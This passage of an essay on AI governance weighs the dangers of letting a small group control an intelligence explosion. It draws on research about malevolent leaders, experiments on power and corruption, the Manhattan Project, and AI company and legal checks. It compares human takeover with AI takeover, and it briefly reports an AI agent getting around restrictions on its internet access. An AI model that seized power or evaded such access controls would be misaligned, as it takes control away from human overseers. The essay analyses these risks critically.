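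Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI with arbitrary goals, and he warns against judging anyone by what they would do as an all-powerful ruler. A commenter on his essay objects that if people were worse off whenever others with different values gained power, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion just to have a larger share of the influence.

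The commenter's example works because the 8 billion have to trade and compromise with one another. Ana and Ben could do the same if neither controlled all the resources. Their disagreement becomes a disaster only when Ana can ignore Ben completely. An equal division between pleasure and variety would give Ben everything he wanted and Ana half of what she wanted. With 90 units of pleasure and 10 of variety, Ana would get 90 per cent of her best result and Ben would still get 36 per cent of his.

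## What power would do to such a group, and what could check it

A group in charge of an intelligence explosion could ignore almost everyone else. That power might attract people who want it for bad reasons, or make decent people behave worse. Even honest and unselfish members could make a mistake that nobody outside the group could correct. A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. Careful recruitment, for example, can keep out sadists but won't stop a sincere group from being wrong.

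### Who seeks power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider what the worst kind of leader could do with advanced technology. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao fit this description. Such people may be overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and fame, and ruthlessness can help them gain both.

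Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists probably look harder for a cruel personality in a leader who did great harm, which weakens the historical evidence. They also say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase wider risks, such as wars between great powers.

The evidence that individual leaders matter at all is better. In a 2005 paper that Althaus and Baumann cite, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Economic growth is only one result of leadership, but the pattern suggests that a leader's character matters most when nobody can overrule the leader, as would be the case with a small group directing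 an intelligence explosion.

Screening could keep some dangerous people out, but the most dangerous are probably the hardest to detect. Most research on psychopathy uses prisoners, who got caught. An equally callous person with good self-control has no reason to see a psychiatrist and can lie on a questionnaire. Experienced politicians also misjudge each other. Winston Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann suggest interviewing former colleagues and, one day, measuring how people's brains respond to the suffering of others, but no reliable test of this kind exists.

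Self-selection makes it much harder to keep dangerous people off the team. If one person in 100 is dangerous, but dangerous people are five times as likely to apply, a team of 50 chosen at random from the applicants has a 91 per cent chance of including at least one. A test that caught four out of five dangerous applicants would lower this to 39 per cent, the same chance as for an untested team drawn at random from the whole population. A project might therefore gain as much by inviting people who had not applied as by testing those who had.

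Some people with great power have used it well. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev and King Juan Carlos of Spain, who both rose within autocratic systems and then helped to open them up. But Francisco Franco had picked Juan Carlos hoping he would preserve the dictatorship, so the case also shows that a ruler can badly misjudge what a chosen successor will do.

### What holding power does to people

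Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is hard to test by observing real leaders, because corrupt people may be more likely to become leaders. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used real money to test how power affects leaders. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders, each with one or three followers. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead choose a more generous split, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who was leading whom.

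Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table gives the share of leaders who enriched themselves at the group's expense. The figures for the Swiss experiment come from a statistical model, and those for the later one are simple counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
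|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

In the Swiss experiment, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options. Only the effect of having more options appeared again in the later experiment, and it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out. Those leaders came from sessions so small that people might have guessed who was leading them, and Giurge and colleagues suggest that leaders may behave better when they are less anonymous. Their main analysis also scored the generous option as more selfish than the default, so the counts in the table are more reliable than their statistical tests.

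Neither experiment clearly shows whether power changed the leaders' character or only the choices they had. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness. With three followers, a leader could take the same 50 points while each follower lost only 20 points instead of 60, which may have felt less cruel. So the results could mean only that people give in to larger temptations and care less about harm that is spread thinly. That would still be worrying for a group in charge of an intelligence explosion, because the group could gain far more than 150 points and spread the harm over billions of people.

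A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to showing corruption over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. The experimenters told everyone the result, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each and gave some of them more power as the game went on. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Selfish choices were most common among leaders with high power and testosterone. If this holds outside the laboratory, a recruit's good record before joining the group is weaker evidence of how she will behave afterwards.

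Much of the older research on power did not give participants any power, but asked them to remember a time when they had been in charge and then measured how they thought or behaved. The results have a poor replication record. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated a 2009 experiment of this kind with 295 people instead of the original 113. They did not find the reported effects on people's readiness to pursue rewards, and only partly reproduced those on stereotyping. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply on behalf of the original study, argues that the new results largely support it and attributes the weaker ones to an unreliable measure.

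In the preregistered studies of *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the first two attempts did not even make participants feel more powerful. Lammers et al. think that asking people to recall having power works only when the memory comes easily, which might explain why it fails with some groups. *When those who know do share* found in five experiments with 1,305 participants that power did not make people less willing to share information.

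The experiments with real money are better evidence than those that asked people to recall having power, but their participants were students who held power for less than an afternoon. The results make it reasonable to expect power to worsen behaviour somewhat, particularly among leaders who can act anonymously and have very profitable options. Nobody can run the most important experiment, which would give a few people enormous power for years.

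### Errors without a bad motive

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have described a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning groups can cause a disaster that most of them would have avoided. When any group can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one, however sensible the others are. Suppose five independent groups could each release a very harmful technology, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 groups, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

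This is a serious argument for having one group in charge, since a single group would make the mistake only 10 per cent of the time. But the five groups could do much better if they had to agree. The table compares four rules and also shows how often each would block a good action if every group had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action is blocked |
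|---|---|---|
| Any of five groups may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One group decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote makes both errors rare only if the groups err independently. Suppose half of each group's 10 per cent chance of error comes from something all five share, such as a faulty safety test. The chance that a majority approves the harmful action is then about 5 per cent, nearly six times as high as it would be with independent errors. Five members of one small group are likely to have even more in common. They have probably studied at the same few universities, read the same papers and recruited one another, so a unanimous vote among them may be little more reliable than one person's opinion.

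### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the closest historical case of brilliant people building something that could change the global balance of power. Many of them had moral reasons for joining. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left Los Alamos when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds, and the authorities made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

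Rotblat later recalled that scientific curiosity was the most common reason others gave for staying after their original reason for building the bomb had disappeared. Some wanted to see whether the theory worked before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers.

Scientists in Chicago, whose part of the work was largely finished, raised more objections. In June 1945 a committee of seven led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. But government advisers had already recommended using the bomb without warning. A scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi then reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

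In July, Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating it at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until the start of August, and Truman apparently never saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

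The objectors' view may have been common. In a poll of 150 scientists in Chicago that July, only 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The most popular choice, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That option was worded vaguely enough that some who chose it may have meant an attack on a real target.

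These scientists moved the project forward but had little influence over its direction, because the army owned the bombs, secrecy kept them from organising, and most of them objected only when the weapon was nearly ready. Their most eminent colleagues, who did have access to the government, disagreed with them. Scientists had more success in 1946, when they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control, but by then they could argue in public.

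An elite group working on AI might have more power than the physicists did if it owned its computers. Its members would still need to decide before they began what would make them stop, when they would lose little by refusing and had no finished system to protect.

### What AI companies have done with their promises

OpenAI's founders worried early on about how much power one person might hold. In 2017 they discussed turning the nonprofit into a company, and Elon Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. In emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over the resulting AI. Musk said he didn't want such control, but they pointed out that he had fought hard for it in the negotiations. They also questioned why Sam Altman wanted to be chief executive.

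The objection worked in that Musk did not get control, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI's board was less successful as a check on Altman. It dismissed him as chief executive in November 2023, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board's legal power was of little use without the support of the staff and the main investor. Employees can also act as a check, but here they used their influence to restore Altman.

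Promises have also weakened under competition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and the new policy gives the company a reason to continue in that situation.

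Companies did pause some of their work later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended outside tests of hacking skills and some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader halt to its most capable models' training and tool use. AI company leaders can evidently stop valuable work even when rivals are close behind. But in each case they stopped after something had gone wrong, and the company itself decided what to pause and when to resume.

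In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with permanent access could find problems much sooner than the METR team that arrived at OpenAI after the July attack. They would be a stronger check if they could publish their findings without permission and someone other than the chief executive could act on them.

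### Why a small group might still be best

A small group can keep secrets better than a large one, which matters if the secret would let anyone build a dangerous AI. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten members and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. Several people passed secrets from the much larger Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But secrecy also kept Szilard's petition from the public, and outsiders can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

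Small groups can also decide quickly. Five people can meet within an hour to shut down a system, while an international committee might need weeks to agree on an agenda. This speed would help most in an emergency the group had already noticed. Faster meetings would not have helped OpenAI in July 2026, because it learned of the attack too late.

The greatest advantage of a small group of exceptional people is that its members can be chosen carefully. A project with ten places can spend months investigating each candidate, which a government or a company with thousands of employees can't do. But founders tend to choose people who agree with them on the questions they consider most important. That makes the group easier to run, but it also makes its members more likely to share the same errors.

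These advantages are a good reason to let a few people stop something dangerous, but a weaker reason to let them permanently decide what the future should contain, because that decision rarely has to be made within an hour.

### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions whether a human dictator would be less bad than an AI that takes over and disregards people completely. Someone who assumes so might accept the risk of a dictatorship to avoid the AI takeover. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, leans only tentatively towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad, and his essay is a rough research note.

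He expects an average AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average person does. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers mostly reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind, and, as Millidge also argues, they can monitor them closely.

But a person or AI that seizes power isn't average. Suppose we score moral quality so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Future AI systems average 1, which is better, but have a standard deviation of 3 because little is known about them. If only those scoring below −1 try to take over, the humans who try will average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. An AI that takes over would then typically be worse than a human who does, even though AI systems are better on average.

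Davidson raises this problem himself but thinks it makes AI seem more dangerous than it is. Whether someone seizes power depends largely on how much they respect laws and other people's consent, and only partly on what they want to achieve. An AI with good aims could still lack that respect if its developers failed to instil it. In the extreme case, where respect and aims were unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 1 in the example. He also doubts that AI would have completely alien goals, since it learns from human concepts.

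The people most likely to seize power may be unusually narcissistic or callous. They could also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, traits that developers have no reason to teach an AI. A human ruler might also make an enormous mistake that a more capable AI would avoid, though Davidson notes that a ruler who took the AI's advice could avoid it too. He also acknowledges that dictators often do harm to stay in power, so one who was completely secure and immensely rich might become kinder.

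Davidson's strongest reservation is about how developers will train future systems. If they train AI mostly on automatically scored tasks, it may learn to care more about efficiency and progress than about people. Such a system might fill the future with well-organised work that benefits nobody. The attack on Hugging Face, 18 months after Davidson published his note, makes it harder to rely on AI systems' good behaviour in conversation.

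A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded the opposite, that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation. Neither side can test its view, because the answer depends on the values of rulers and AI systems that don't exist yet.

The comparison still matters for policy. Suppose putting a small group in charge would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 10 per cent but raise the chance of a human takeover from 5 to 20 per cent. The plan would be worthwhile only if a human takeover were less than two-thirds as bad as an AI takeover. If Davidson is even roughly right, the plan would fail that test. A supporter of the small group therefore can't assume that any human ruler is better than any AI.

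### When a mistake becomes permanent

Past tyrannies have ended partly because tyrants die. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners after his death in 1953, and China changed course after Mao died in 1976. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had commanded obedient AI and been able to live on as a computer simulation. Such a ruler would not age, need human soldiers or fear a rebellion. This would be an extreme case of value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future and is very hard to change.

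A bad regime with a one in five chance of falling or reforming in each generation would have about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. If technology cut the chance of falling or reforming to one in 1,000 per generation, the regime would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long. Even if its rulers were no worse than before, people could no longer expect the regime to end within that time.

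Even a well-meaning group could lock in a serious wrong. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and a well-meaning group from one of them might have made it permanent. A group today probably has moral blind spots too, and it can't keep them out of its plans because it doesn't know what they are. Greater intelligence might help it find some of them, but the evidence on myside bias gives little reason to count on that.

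In *Not Taking Over the World*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that good intentions don't solve this problem. He asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power if he did not want to take over the world. If Hanson did nothing, people would go on suffering and dying when he could have prevented it. If he shared the power equally, he would still be deciding everyone's future, because he would have to settle who counted as a person and what people could do to one another.

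Yudkowsky is right that a group with that much power can't avoid influencing the future, but it can choose how much to decide. A group that forbids a short list of irreversible acts, such as releasing a deadly virus, leaves far more to other people than one that chooses the best way for everyone to live. It could also set a date on which its powers expire, but a group nobody can resist could cancel that date, so somebody else must be able to enforce it.

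### Who should have access to enhancement

Wide access to enhancement would give a small group equals who could understand and oppose it. If one enhanced person in 100 is dangerous, a million enhanced people would include 10,000 dangerous ones, but also 990,000 others who could notice what they were doing. Restricting enhancement to 50 trusted people would create far fewer dangerous people, but nobody outside the group could match its members.

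The better policy depends on how much harm one person can do alone. Wide access makes seizing power harder if doing so takes the cooperation of many people. But if one brilliant person could build a deadly virus or an uncontrollable AI at home, every additional genius would increase the risk, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to a million people instead of five groups.

Althaus and Baumann, who do not campaign for genetic enhancement, argue that if it happens, parents or clinics should also select against extreme psychopathy and sadism, because highly intelligent people are likely to gain great influence. One of their suggestions is to avoid embryos whose genetic scores for such traits are in the top 1 per cent, which would hardly change the average child.

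Selecting against malevolence with a weak genetic score would do little to reduce the number of extremely malevolent people. If a score explained 4 per cent of the variance in malevolence, avoiding the top 1 per cent of scores would prevent only about 3 per cent of the births of people in the top 1 per cent for malevolence. Althaus and Baumann expect selection on personality to be difficult, and they warn against shifting any trait by more than one or two standard deviations because too much trust, for example, would make people easy to exploit. A dictatorship could also label independence as antisocial and select against it.

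Gradual enhancement would let society see how one group of people behaved before it created a more capable one. If children gained one standard deviation at a time and each step took 20 years to assess, reaching an IQ of 205 would take 140 years. Enhancing adults in small steps would be faster, if anyone discovers how to do it. In both cases, society would have to keep observing the enhanced people after they gained real authority, because the honest students in the Swiss experiment behaved well until they had more power.

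### Dividing authority

In both experiments on power, leaders were more selfish when they had an extra, very profitable option. Removing the most dangerous options may therefore protect people better than choosing a virtuous leader and hoping she won't use them. For instance, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own executives, and let outsiders test whether the systems do refuse.

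Authority can also be divided by the kind of decision. Any one of several bodies might have the right to stop a training run for a month, because an unnecessary delay can usually be made up. An irreversible step, such as giving an AI control of a country's weapons, could require all of them to agree. Requiring agreement will sometimes block a good action, but this is worthwhile when a harmful one would be permanent.

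Such a division works only if the bodies have separate sources of information and real control over something the project needs. A government that can cut off the electricity has a veto even if nobody listens to its opinion, but a committee that the chief executive appoints, pays and briefs has none, whatever its charter promises. Shared decisions take time, which matters more when there are rivals abroad, and a country that fears losing a race may remove the checks. An agreement between the leading countries would reduce that pressure, but each would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

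### Outside audits and the law

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of protection that each company should have: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

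According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies met members of the government's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee hold the first review by the end of January. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that a federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due around the start of February.

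Because the accord sets dates, anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose an evaluator it likes and may replace one it finds too strict. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems, but its members owe their positions to that company. A company that ignored the accord would lose some public trust but would not be breaking the law.

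Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The House had passed it 110–0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of it is not yet in force. From 1 January 2027, companies must file disclosure statements and may not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections begin a year later.

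The law addresses several of the dangers posed by a small group. Large developers will have to give employees an anonymous way to report problems, and may not punish them for reporting, so someone in Rotblat's position could explain his reasons. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that developers' published safety plans must also cover risks from models they use internally. This matters because a group that wanted to seize power would probably keep its best system to itself.

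But audits need standards, and few exist for AI. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the law would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements without established national rules (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). The bill's sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting companies can do the audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to an audit, and no fine would deter a group that expected to control the world.

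The law might also miss the kind of group that premise 5 is about. It requires audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A laboratory that sold nothing until it had built superintelligence, as Safe Superintelligence originally planned, could have billions from investors and still fall below the revenue threshold. If a few researchers found the simple and efficient learning method that Byrnes expects, they might never reach the computing threshold either. A law could cover such groups by also counting investment and measuring what a system can do, but the state would first have to know they existed.
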